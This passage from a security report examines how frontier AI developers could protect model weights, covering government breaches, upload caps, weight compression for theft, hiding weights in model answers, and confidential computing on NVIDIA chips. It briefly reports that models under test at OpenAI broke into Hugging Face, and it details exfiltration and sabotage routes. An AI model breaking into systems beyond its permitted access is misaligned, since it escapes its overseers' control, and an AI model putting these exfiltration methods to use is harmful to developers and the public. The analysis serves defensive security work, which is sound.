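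Skeptics can also point to Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Iran took serious steps to protect it, but the United States and Israel still sabotaged its centrifuges with the Stuxnet malware. The operation reportedly cost around a billion dollars, which is the budget RAND assumes for its highest class of attacker. If a government could not keep such an attacker out of one of its most closely guarded sites, a company with foreign suppliers and thousands of staff might do worse. However, Natanz is better evidence about sabotage than about theft, because stealing model weights requires moving terabytes out of a facility, whereas Stuxnet's makers had to get only a small program into the plant.

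Developers have expressed some of the same doubts. In its May 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. Its August risk report put state attackers outside the scope of its protections for model weights, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that the company also said no leading developer had reached the security level needed against such attackers.

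In December, the Financial Times reported on security assessments that rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below RAND's level 3, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that this was far too low to stop China.

These statements show that the companies are not ready, but they don't show that the companies never could be. Anthropic has since made a little progress. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, though without the matching physical protections, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

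### Five breaches under government rules

Governments have applied strict rules to their own systems for decades, so their failures offer a partial test of the skeptics' claim.

| Breach | Rules that applied | Followed or broken | Control that would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden, 2013: a contractor copied secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA) | Rules for intelligence systems and secure rooms; Top Secret clearance | Snowden broke them, using access the agency had approved | A second person to approve administrators' sensitive actions |
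| US personnel records, 2015: Chinese hackers took background-check files on 21.5 million people | NIST's catalog and federal baselines | The agency broke them | Login with a smart card as well as a password |
| SolarWinds, 2020: Russian intelligence hid a back door in a software update | Federal baselines, at the agencies that used the software | Many agencies followed the rule on updates | Blocking outgoing connections by default; a protected process for building software |
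| Microsoft, 2023: Chinese hackers read US officials' email | FedRAMP | Microsoft held an authorization but managed its keys badly | Regular replacement of keys; storage of keys in special hardware |
| Teixeira, 2023: an Air National Guard technician posted secret documents online | Rules for intelligence systems and secure rooms; Top Secret clearance | Teixeira broke them, and so did colleagues who failed to report him | Checks on what staff search for and print |

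Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both held clearances and worked inside accredited facilities. Snowden was a system administrator, and moving files was part of his job. Soon after his leaks, the NSA announced a two-person rule for administrators. Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had still not fully carried out its own fixes. It had too many privileged users and had not consistently locked the server racks in its data centers.

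Teixeira's supervisors saw him taking notes on classified material and warned him, but he kept his access. Air Force investigators later found that anyone on the night shift could print large numbers of documents without supervision. Neither man had the backing of a foreign state. A state that recruited someone equally trusted could add money, planning and patience, so these cases strongly support the skeptics' argument about insiders.

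The theft from the Office of Personnel Management, which held the background checks, is weaker evidence because the agency was not following federal security rules. In 2014, its inspector general found 11 major systems running without a valid authorization and advised the agency to consider shutting them down. None of its 47 major applications required the smart cards that federal policy called for, and the hackers got in with a contractor's stolen login.

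SolarWinds is harder for supporters of standards to explain. The company made software for managing networks, and about 18,000 customers downloaded an infected update. Customers installed the back door by keeping their software current, as control SI-2 requires for security fixes. The update also carried a genuine digital signature, so checking the signature did not reveal the back door. The Russians then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

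Another control could have stopped them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the infected servers would have neutralized the malware. NIST's moderate and high baselines already required agencies to block network traffic by default and allow it only by exception.

In the Microsoft case, the hackers stole a key that the company used to sign login tokens. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let the hackers use it to open government mailboxes too. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after doing so caused an outage, and had not automated the process. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

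Control SC-12 covers key management and is in all three NIST baselines, but each organization sets its own requirements. An authorized company could therefore keep a key for seven years. The State Department discovered the intrusion with an alert its own staff had written, using detailed logs that Microsoft sold as an extra at the time.

In each of the five cases, specialists already knew of a control that could have prevented the breach or limited the damage, so an authorization is poor evidence that a system is secure. But the cases do not show that a leading state can defeat any defense, because the Chinese and Russian hackers had easier ways in. None of the systems had the many independent layers that RAND calls for at SL5, and nobody has yet seen a top-priority operation attempted against a site that has them.

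### Breaches at AI developers

The documented breaches at AI developers have involved documents and access more than model weights. Thiergart cites a Chinese engineer at Google who took more than 500 documents on the company's chip designs, although Google has one of the best security reputations in the industry. According to US prosecutors, who brought charges in 2024, the engineer pasted the material into a notes program on a work laptop, saved it as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The files were small, so a limit on outgoing data designed to stop terabytes of weights would not have blocked them.

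In 2026, a few contractors obtained an access key for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model offered only to selected organizations, and could then hold unrestricted conversations with it. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The contractors did not get the weights, but Mowshowitz points out that someone with such access could collect the model's answers to train an imitation. Securing the weights would not have prevented that, because the contractors reached the model through the service it was built to provide.

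### Compliance as paperwork

Critics argue that compliance rewards a company for producing evidence an auditor will accept, which may not be the same as keeping intruders out. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared US security rules in fields such as nuclear power, health care and defense contracting. One security expert told them that organizations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they have finished the list.

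The Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. Auditors who visited a sample of contractors in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and handled sensitive information poorly. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools used to check merchants missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

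Rules also go out of date. Federal officials left their cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. AI hardware and software change much faster than chemical plants do, so a fixed list of requirements for an AI data center could be outdated within a year or two.

By contrast, one security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for contractors with classified information were easier to understand and follow because they left little room for interpretation. Independent checks revealed the contractors' failures in 2019, so those failures support better auditing as much as they count against standards. The RAND team could not determine which sets of rules produce the best security, because too little data on the companies' actual performance is public. For the same reason, nobody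 can use these cases to show that compliance is useless.

### What compliance costs

The direct costs of meeting a standard look small beside the cost of a leading model. The Defense Department estimated that a large contractor would spend about $21 million to implement the extra measures for Level 3 of its certification scheme, then about $4 million a year to maintain them. RAND cites that certification at SL3. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that cloud companies' and agencies' estimates of FedRAMP costs ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. The contractor's $21 million would be about 2 percent of what a developer spends on a $1 billion training run.

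Delay has often been a bigger problem than price. FedRAMP authorizations commonly took a year or more, and Mitch and colleagues found that some agencies turned to uncertified services while they waited, so slow approval can make security worse. But much of the delay was time spent in the queue, which could be shortened without weakening the rules. In 2025, the program reported cutting the wait for its final review from more than a year to about five weeks.

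Secure construction can take far longer when something goes wrong. The United States began building a new embassy in Moscow in 1979 and stopped in 1985 after finding listening devices embedded in the structure. American workers with clearances later replaced the top two floors with four secure ones, for more than $200 million. The building opened in 2000, 21 years after work began. This is an extreme case, because Soviet workers had made the concrete parts out of the Americans' sight. A company building in its own country has much more control over its contractors. Still, the embassy shows that the order of work matters, because a flaw in the concrete is much harder to fix than a flaw in software.

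Security measures hurt AI companies most by slowing research, since limits on access and shared knowledge leave fewer people to work on each problem. Brundage estimated in early 2025 that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, and argued that a measure that slowed research by half would be untenable. A company working at half speed would lose six months of progress in a year, while a 10 percent slowdown would set it back a little over one month, which a leader might accept.

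Nobody knows yet which of these figures is closer to the truth for SL5. Anthropic has been running work in its prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, but its October update did not give a figure. At least one developer has accepted some slowdown after an incident. Conger writes in *Autonomous Threat* that OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity" after models it was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, in July 2026.

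Ambitious security projects also compete with basic ones for the same engineers. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its isolation project by four and a half months so that its staff could work on a long list of smaller improvements. It reasoned that security depends on the weakest link and that a company has to get many small things right. The personnel-records and Microsoft breaches both began with neglected basics, which supports fixing problems such as old keys still in use before building shielded walls.

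Skeptics add that the benefit may be small even if the protection works, because a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers. Brundage replies that imitation has limits. He had not seen proof that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on answers from OpenAI's o1, but even if it did, R1 scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests. Some states would still want the original weights, and the developer would need a way to protect them.

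### The value of slowing a thief down

Defenders of strict standards reply to any list of breaches that failures make headlines, while prevented thefts leave little trace. Five famous cases, drawn from many thousands of authorized systems, cannot give a failure rate. But the best spies also leave little trace. Microsoft, for instance, never established how the hackers got its key. The public record therefore probably undercounts both the attacks that standards stopped and those that succeeded.

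Brundage cites two security successes. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, although governments have to keep these weapons ready for use. The companies that issue the master keys behind secure websites also routinely protect them, and they do so while billions of people rely on those keys every day.

The second example is closer to an AI service but less reassuring after the Microsoft breach, in which hackers did steal a valuable signing key. In the nuclear example, guards kept the bombs safe, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of their design to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, the secret US laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Brundage expects something similar in AI and thinks companies should concentrate on protecting the weights of their most capable models, because protecting a large share of their research ideas would cost too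 much.

Protection can also be worth paying for even if it sometimes fails. Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing a model's weights each year, and better security cuts this to 10 percent. The chance that the weights are still safe after three years rises from about 13 percent to 73 percent. Even a successful theft may not matter much if the developer has already replaced the model. States also have to ration their top-priority operations, so they may pass over a harder target. Brundage's goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than building an equivalent one.

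This reasoning works better for commercial secrets than for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A company can recover from losing a several-month lead, but a single stolen copy of a dangerous model could do lasting harm, and the developer could not get the copy back. For such a model, a 27 percent chance of theft over three years may still be too high.

The last reply is that a leading model's weights are far larger than the files Snowden and the Google engineer took, so hardware that slows all outgoing data might stop a theft that people and software had missed.

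## Whether limits on outgoing data can keep model weights inside

Slowing outgoing data would do little to protect most secrets, because they are small. A page of text has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, so a spy with a hidden channel carrying 10 bits a second could send it out of a classified network in 40 minutes. At the same speed, two terabytes of model weights would take about 50,000 years. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size, which also means nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation.

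Classified networks protect documents mainly by inspecting outgoing data. An AI developer can also limit how much data leaves, but the limit has to be high enough to allow the developer's own work.

### How guards inspect outgoing data

Government agencies often need to move information between networks with different classifications. They do this through a cross-domain solution, a controlled gateway whose main component is often called a guard. The Australian Signals Directorate advises in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) that the gateway should block everything by default and pass only data that match rules set in advance. Some gateways also use data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction.

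Suppose a ship reports its position from a classified network to a less sensitive one. The guard could check that the message has the expected fields, that each field holds a plausible number and that nothing else is attached. If any check fails, the guard blocks the message.

This works well for rigid formats, but a photograph or a long document offers almost unlimited ways to hide data. The Directorate warns that a gateway for such complex material probably cannot eliminate theft, only reduce the capacity of the hidden channels. That is a serious weakness when the secret is one page long, but model weights are so much larger that a small enough channel may be nearly as safe as none.

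A model's answers are also complex material. If an intruder hid pieces of the weights in the wording of those answers, a guard that checks format and forbidden words would not detect them, because the text would still read as ordinary English.

The United States has separate rules for guards. CSIAC (2024), a Defense Department information center, lists a February 2023 overlay for them under CNSSI 1253. An NSA office sets the security requirements and oversees testing, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The office keeps its library of standards on Intelink, a group of government networks, so a company without government ties may be unable to read them.

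### The hardware cap in the draft SL5 standard

NIST describes control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", as closely related to guards. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues instead base the control on the hardware cap on data leaving a weight enclave. They still want developers to look for hidden data and unusual traffic, but the cap should hold even if every other check fails.

Limits on outgoing data can keep model weights inside only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls. A developer can reduce the outputs by keeping systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, combining results before sending them, and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

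The hardware that enforces an upload limit can be simple. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests cables physically incapable of fast uploads, along with several independent devices that count the outgoing data. Some of these devices could come from unusual manufacturing processes, to reduce the risk that they all contain the same back door.

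The cap has to cover every way out, including the management networks and covert channels that IAPS lists alongside the main network. If the server controllers send their logs over a fast link, an intruder could send the weights over that link and avoid the slow main one. The cap does not stop someone from carrying out a two-terabyte drive, although Greenblatt would count it as a big win if thieves had to enter the building. It also does not stop an intruder from using the model in place by running unmonitored requests on the developer's own machines.

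At least one developer, Anthropic, has started to use such limits. In May 2025, it announced preliminary controls on outgoing bandwidth, which block suspicious traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. The company did not publish the limits, but it expected to lower them over time until a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out before being caught. These controls depend partly on detection, whereas the SL5 cap is meant to work without it.

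### How long a theft would take

The time needed to send model weights out of a data center is their size divided by the transfer rate. Two terabytes of weights are 1.6 × 10^13 bits. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for an office network, a thief who had the whole link could send them in about 4.4 hours. At one megabit per second, it would take about 185 days.

A service that sends its users one million tokens a second needs 32 megabits per second, at four bytes per token. Its legitimate output adds up to the size of the weights in less than six days. A cap high enough to let this service run cannot, by itself, keep the weights inside for a useful length of time.

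One million tokens a second is a realistic figure. Greenblatt cites a 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 1.5 million tokens a second across all its models. Images make the problem worse, since a one-megabyte image takes up as much of the cap as 250,000 tokens.

A thief can also compress the weights before sending them out. Companies that compress a model for their own use have to keep it fast and accurate, which limits them to about a quarter of the original size. A thief can compress further, because a damaged copy can be repaired afterward with some extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it about 16-fold, and after repair its accuracy on a broad knowledge test was 1.6 percent lower.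 The repair used about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training.

They suspect that larger models can shrink even more, perhaps 100-fold. The evidence for this is weaker because they only measured how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals, and did not repair and test those models.

Sixteen-fold compression would cut the 185 days to about 12, giving the defender less time to notice. If the security team has a 1 percent chance of catching the thief each day, that cut would raise the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 16 percent to 89 percent.

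### Making the answers smaller

The defender can use compression too. Greenblatt proposes two linked data centers. The inner one holds the valuable model, and the outer one holds a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. Both sites can predict the weaker model's output, so the inner site has to send only the information needed to correct those predictions. The outer site reconstructs the full answer and passes it to the user.

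Greenblatt hoped for as little as 0.1 bits per token, but an early experiment suggested that this would be hard to reach. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) have since losslessly compressed real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size, or roughly 1.5 bits per token. At that rate, the service in the example would need only 1.5 megabits per second, and its compressed output would take about four months to match the size of the weights.

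But if the thief compresses the weights 16-fold, the four months become eight days, so the two kinds of compression almost cancel out.

Rinberg and Carrell's team also tried a much tighter channel, in which a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer. Only ten bits have to leave the inner site. On school mathematics problems that the small model had failed and the large one could solve, this method corrected 23 percent of the answers. But the small model corrected 19 percent when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement did not come from the large model. The method may suit a very dangerous model that a few people consult on questions with checkable answers, but it is far from a substitute for normal access.

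The table compares several uses, assuming that a thief could take over the whole channel.

| Use | Time to send 2 TB of weights | Time after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers who each take out 1 MB of text a day | 5.5 years | 4 months |
| RAND's SL5 limit of 50 GB a month | 3.3 years | 2.5 months |
| Public service, one million tokens a second, answers compressed | 4 months | 8 days |
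| The same service, answers not compressed | 6 days | 9 hours |
| Training across sites, with gradients exchanged every 10 seconds | 10 seconds | Under 1 second |

The cap works best for internal use by people. One megabyte is about 170,000 words, more than anyone could read in a day, so a company could probably set a stricter limit without disrupting its staff. AI agents that do research can read and write far more than people, so a company would have to keep most of their traffic with the protected model inside the enclave.

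For a popular public service, an upload limit can only delay theft of the weights. Small, cheap models are the hardest to protect this way because they have fewer weights and often more users. Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense.

### Checking answers for hidden weights

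A thief who hides weights in ordinary answers can normally use only part of the outgoing data to carry them, because the answers still have to make sense. The developer can reduce that part further by checking whether the model really produced the answers.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a separate, trusted server that repeats a request with the same random seed and compares its result with what the original server sent. Small differences are normal because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. An intruder who changes words to hide data causes larger differences, so they have to hide very little at a time to avoid detection.

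In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the hidden channel to less than 0.5 percent of its former capacity. For a one-terabyte model, this could extend a theft from about one day to more than 200 days. In the worked example, the same 200-fold slowdown would extend the theft from six days to about three years, or ten weeks if the thief compressed the weights 16-fold.

This makes a cap more plausible for a public service, but it also assumes that the intruder does not control the checking server and that the method works as well on much larger models. The developer also needs a hard limit on the site's total output, since an intruder who did not mind being detected could use 10,000 servers at once and finish before anyone responded.

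### Training across several sites

Companies connect data centers because one site may not have enough power or cooling for a large training run. Dedicated fiber lets the sites work together in nearly real time, but Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept the traffic or insert themselves between the sites.

The links between training sites conflict with the cap on outgoing data. In ordinary training across sites, each site works on part of the data and then exchanges gradients with the others. A full set of gradients is about as large as the weights, or two terabytes in this example. To exchange them every ten seconds, a site must send 1.6 terabits per second, which is enough to send out the entire model in ten seconds. Sites that exchanged gradients only once a day would still need a link that could send out the weights in a day.

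*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the same kind of limit as a way to prevent secret training across several groups of chips. A link that takes ten hours to transfer the gradients may be slow enough to discourage such training, but a thief could use it to steal the weights in ten hours, which is much too fast for security.

Thiergart and colleagues avoid the conflict by forbidding direct network links between enclaves and sending large transfers on encrypted drives. They speculate that some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, could work with one delivery of gradients a day. If a training run needs more frequent deliveries, a company would have to fit the whole run into one building or give up this part of the standard.

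A company could instead treat two linked sites as one large enclave and cap only the data that leaves it. The fast cable between the sites would then lie inside the boundary, and anyone who tapped it and defeated its encryption could copy the model. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a long-distance link can be secured well enough against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They have asked for evidence and may change the rule.

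### Encryption between facilities

The draft does allow encrypted links between sites for the parts of the SL5 Network that do not hold protected weights. Under the NSA's "Rule of Two", each end of a link has at least two encryptors in a row, from different manufacturers. The first encrypts the data, the second encrypts the result, and the encryptors at the other end reverse the process. Traffic between chips needs separate encryption.

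If each product has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that a particular attacker can use, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both contain one is 0.25 percent. But two manufacturers may buy the same chip or use the same open-source code. The draft requires different companies but does not explicitly require different components, so the real benefit could be smaller.

Adding devices also adds failures. The encryptors should fail closed, meaning a broken one stops traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. A link with four devices, each working 99.9 percent of the time, would be down for about 35 hours a year. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how to provide spares.

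Thiergart and colleagues require each device to meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. A laboratory tests the product against published requirements, which at this level include responding to attempts to open it. They think the stronger, NSA-certified Type 1 devices may be preferable where the government cooperates, and they leave open whether two Level 3 devices are enough against a leading state.

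Even perfect encryption would not replace the cap on outgoing data. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, but an intruder inside the enclave can still send stolen weights out through an encrypted link.

### Measurements that would set the cap

The draft gives no number for the cap and says that each developer should base it on the model's size and the expected attacker. The highest safe rate for outgoing data is the size of the smallest useful copy of the weights, divided by both the time the weights must stay safe and the share of the traffic a thief could use.

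For example, 16-fold compression reduces two terabytes of weights to 125 gigabytes, or 10^12 bits. If a thief could use the whole channel, outgoing data would have to be capped at about 16 kilobits per second for the theft to take two years. With well-compressed text, that cap allows roughly 10,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a research staff but only a hundredth of what the public service in the example needs.

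To replace these assumptions with real values, a developer would need several measurements:

- How small a copy of its own largest model can be and still work after repair. The published repair tests used far smaller models.
- How much data must leave a working enclave over several months, including logs, maintenance traffic and busy periods. Anthropic found that setting limits forced it to learn where its data was going, so other companies may not know this yet.
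- How much a hostile test team can hide in real answers without being caught, and how much it can send in other ways, such as by varying the timing of messages.
- How long the security team takes to find and remove an intruder, and how long the model remains worth stealing.

Developers can measure most of this now, without new chips or buildings. But the size of a leading model and the amount of text it produces are usually trade secrets, so outsiders cannot work out a suitable cap for a particular company or check the one it has chosen.

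## Whether AI chips and their networks can enforce the required controls

A cap on outgoing data works at the edge of the weight enclave, where all traffic passes through a few links. Most other technical controls have to work inside the enclave, among tens of thousands of accelerators. These controls need an enforcement point, where a device or program can detect an action and block it. Ordinary data centers have many enforcement points, but AI clusters lack several of them.

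### Traffic inside the accelerator fabric

Control SC-7, "Boundary Protection", requires an organization to monitor and control communications at a system's outer boundary and at key points inside it. NIST's examples of such points include firewalls, gateways and routers. The control works only if traffic passes through a device that can examine and stop it.

Traffic in the accelerator fabric passes through switches built for speed. Machines often use remote direct memory access, which writes data straight into another machine's memory without involving its operating system, so security software running on that operating system does not detect the data arriving. The volume of traffic is also too large to inspect. In the newest rack from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI accelerators, the links between 72 accelerators carry up to 260 terabytes a second. The company's BlueField-4 security processor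 handles 800 gigabits a second, so it would take about 2,600 of them to inspect all the traffic on those links.

The draft SL5 standard calls for encrypting every link between accelerators. This prevents someone who taps a cable from reading the traffic, but it also prevents any inspection device on the link from reading it. Some switches add up gradients from many accelerators and pass on the total, which NVIDIA says can halve the traffic for that operation. A switch has to read the gradients to add them, so a developer that uses this feature has to trust its switches as much as its accelerators.

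The main substitute for filtering traffic on the fabric is to control which devices and programs can use it. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to authenticate each other before exchanging data and to run only signed code. The chips then do much of what a firewall normally would.

### Monitoring at cluster speed

SI-4, "System Monitoring", requires an organization to detect attacks and unauthorized connections. Security teams usually do this by copying traffic or collecting logs and searching them for signs of an intruder. In an AI cluster, those signs may be too small to notice. At full capacity, one rack could transfer two terabytes of model weights in less than a hundredth of a second, so copying them between machines inside the cluster would barely affect total traffic.

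Operators can monitor traffic patterns without reading the contents. NVIDIA's switches report detailed statistics on each link, and training traffic is repetitive, so an unexpected transfer to a storage server might stand out. Such a transfer is harder to spot in traffic from a public-facing service, which is less regular.

The team then has to decide what to do about an alarm. If 100,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each, stopping them for a day to investigate costs $4.8 million. After stopping one run for a false alarm, the team may hesitate to stop another.

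Measures that protect the weights can also make an intruder harder to detect. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that NVIDIA's profiling tools turn off accelerator tracing in confidential mode. NVIDIA designed the tools this way to keep them from leaking protected data, but as a result defenders can see less of what the accelerators are doing.

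### The management plane

MA-4, "Nonlocal Maintenance", requires an organization to approve and monitor remote maintenance, and to close the connection when the work ends. This suits a technician who logs in to repair one server. But in an AI cluster, automated software stays connected to the baseboard management controllers all the time to read temperatures and restart failed machines, so there may be no session for anyone to approve or close.

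A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight in each server, has 12,500 of these controllers. They share management networks and often run the same firmware, so one flaw or stolen password may work on thousands of them. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses, including leaked credentials, remote access through insecure interfaces, and ways to move from the controller into the server. From there, an intruder can plant malicious code in the server's startup firmware, where it survives reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk.

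Operators can limit the damage by splitting the management network into small groups and requiring a second approval for dangerous commands, such as firmware updates. NVIDIA's newer racks also move much of the control software from the processors that run customers' work to BlueField-4. This creates an enforcement point that an intruder on those processors cannot easily reach, but a flaw in BlueField's software could affect every machine that relies on it.

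### Checkpoints

CP-9, "System Backup", requires an organization to copy its data at chosen intervals and protect the copies. Keeping ordinary backups in several places protects against data loss, and the owner can lock them away because it rarely needs them. But anyone who steals a model checkpoint has a complete copy of the model, and the training software may need to read the checkpoint within minutes of a failure. A training run that saved a checkpoint every hour for 60 days would produce 1,440 of them.

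A saboteur could also alter a checkpoint and then cause a crash, so that the engineers restart the run from the altered version. A digital signature would reveal a change made after the checkpoint was saved, but not one made during training.

Existing tools can close much of this gap. A developer can sign each checkpoint, encrypt it with a key that only approved machines can obtain, and delete old copies promptly. It may also be able to keep fewer checkpoints. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique called dynamic replay, in which the machines still running after a failure recompute only the lost part of a training step instead of restarting from a checkpoint.

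### Sabotage that looks like a broken chip

SI-7, the control on software and information integrity, requires tools that detect unauthorized changes. These tools usually compare a file with a known good version. A gradient that has never been computed before has no known good version, so the tools cannot tell whether an accelerator computed it correctly.

Defective chips can silently corrupt data, and an attacker can imitate that corruption. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which a Rowhammer-style attack, which disturbs memory cells until their stored values change, badly reduced the accuracy of models running on GPUs. An engineer who saw the effects might mistake them for a defect and replace the chip.

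Engineers can repeat a suspicious calculation on other chips. If the error occurs on only one chip, that chip is probably defective. If it occurs on every chip, they should check the code and data. The test isn't conclusive, since a careful saboteur could tamper with a single chip.

Repeating every calculation would double the cost of computing, so developers have to repeat only a sample. A developer that repeats a random 1 percent of all calculations has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one of 100 that a saboteur altered. Google combines software checks with hardware screening and redundancy. NVIDIA's newest accelerators, the Rubin generation, test themselves when idle. Self-tests can find worn or faulty circuits, but they may miss deliberate changes to the code or the training data.

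### How confidential computing and attestation work

Several of these substitutes depend on the accelerator itself, which must prove its identity, block unapproved code and keep its memory private. Confidential computing is the main technology for this. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked it fourth in importance among possible AI security projects.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe much of the process on NVIDIA's chips. A model's owner could use it as follows:

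1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a unique key into each accelerator, which gives the chip a permanent identity.
2. When the accelerator starts, a built-in component called the root of trust checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. The chip will not run firmware that fails the check.
3. The server's main processor, or CPU, creates a confidential virtual machine. It encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the host's own software never has.
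4. The accelerator and the confidential virtual machine set up an encrypted connection.
5. The CPU and the accelerator each produce a signed report of their identity and the software they have loaded. This is attestation. The owner checks the signatures and compares the reports with a list of approved versions.
6. If everything matches, the owner releases the key to the model weights. The weights enter the protected environment in encrypted form, and the accelerator uses them there.

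An intruder who controls the host's operating system now sees only encrypted data. On many current systems, the CPU and the accelerator exchange encrypted data through shared areas of memory called bounce buffers. Newer systems can encrypt the connection directly, but only if the CPU, the accelerator and any switch between them support it.

Attestation shows which software is running, not whether it is safe. NVIDIA warns that its confidential containers do not protect against flaws in an application or against an operator who shuts it down. If an approved serving program has a flaw that reveals the weights, it will still pass attestation.

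The owner also has to trust the manufacturer. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that only one component of NVIDIA's system, a piece of driver software, was open source. The paper pieces together the rest from scattered documents and experiments, and relies on informed guesses for some parts. An attacker with a state's resources may understand the system better than NVIDIA's customers do.

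### What current chips offer

The draft SL5 standard requires more than ordinary confidential computing. The table compares its main chip requirements with NVIDIA's last three generations.

| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accelerator's own root of trust, with attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes, with attestation for the whole rack |
| Memory the host cannot read, under the accelerator's control | Partly; it depends on the CPU | Partly; it depends on the CPU | Partly; the CPU and accelerators share one protected environment |
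| Encrypted links between accelerators | No | Yes | Yes, and to the CPU |
| Signatures on all code that runs on the accelerator | Firmware only | Firmware only | Attestation covers the workload, but NVIDIA does not describe signatures on each operation |
| Tamper protection for the cores and memory | Physical attacks are out of scope | Physical attacks are out of scope | Not among the rack protections NVIDIA lists |

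The clearest progress is in protecting the links between accelerators. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100, Hopper's main chip, encrypted neither its high-bandwidth memory nor its direct links to other accelerators, and that Blackwell encrypts both. Rubin extends protection to a whole rack.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires each accelerator to keep the host out of its memory even if the CPU is compromised. NVIDIA's Rubin does not meet this requirement. It instead brings the new Vera CPU into the protected environment, which is simpler for customers, but a flaw in the CPU could still expose the weights.

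Even with signed code, an intruder who can run only approved operations might combine them in an order that leaks data. The draft suggests either firmware that accepts only approved sequences or large blocks of operations that engineers have checked in advance. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, checks sequences and leaves the CPU out of the trusted part of the system. It shows that the draft's demands are technically plausible, but Thiergart and colleagues list the use of such checks for training and research as an open question.

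A feature may also reach customers later than the chip does. NVIDIA says its Rubin racks are in full production, but in late October Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, listed them as "expected" rather than supported. It listed Blackwell racks with NVIDIA's older Grace CPU the same way. NVIDIA's comparison shows no confidential computing for Grace, so these racks lack the CPU half of the usual arrangement. An alternative for them was announced in October, but it requires tenants to secure the operating system and all other software themselves.

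Leading developers also use other companies' chips. Jang reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic trains and runs models on chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, and that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. A developer that puts the same weights on all three companies' chips has to secure them all, because a thief needs only one copy.

### What the protection costs

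The slowdown from confidential computing has shrunk enough that it is no longer a strong reason to avoid the technology when serving models. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same work on the same Blackwell machine with and without this protection.

| Work on Blackwell accelerators | Measured loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Serving a model, with well-configured software | 1 to 3 percent |
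| Serving a model, with standard software | 30 to 40 percent in some configurations |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10 to 13 percent |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from how the CPU sends commands. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and one widely used serving program sent about 185 commands per step, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to each step. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by grouping the commands in advance. Software patches removed another delay that had left the accelerator idle.

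NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead for serving. Both companies benefit from reporting low overhead, but the paired tests are fairly strong evidence for the specific machine tested. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found delays of about 21 percent for one model and 27 to 30 percent for another. That study used a different setup, so newer chips may not account for all of the improvement.

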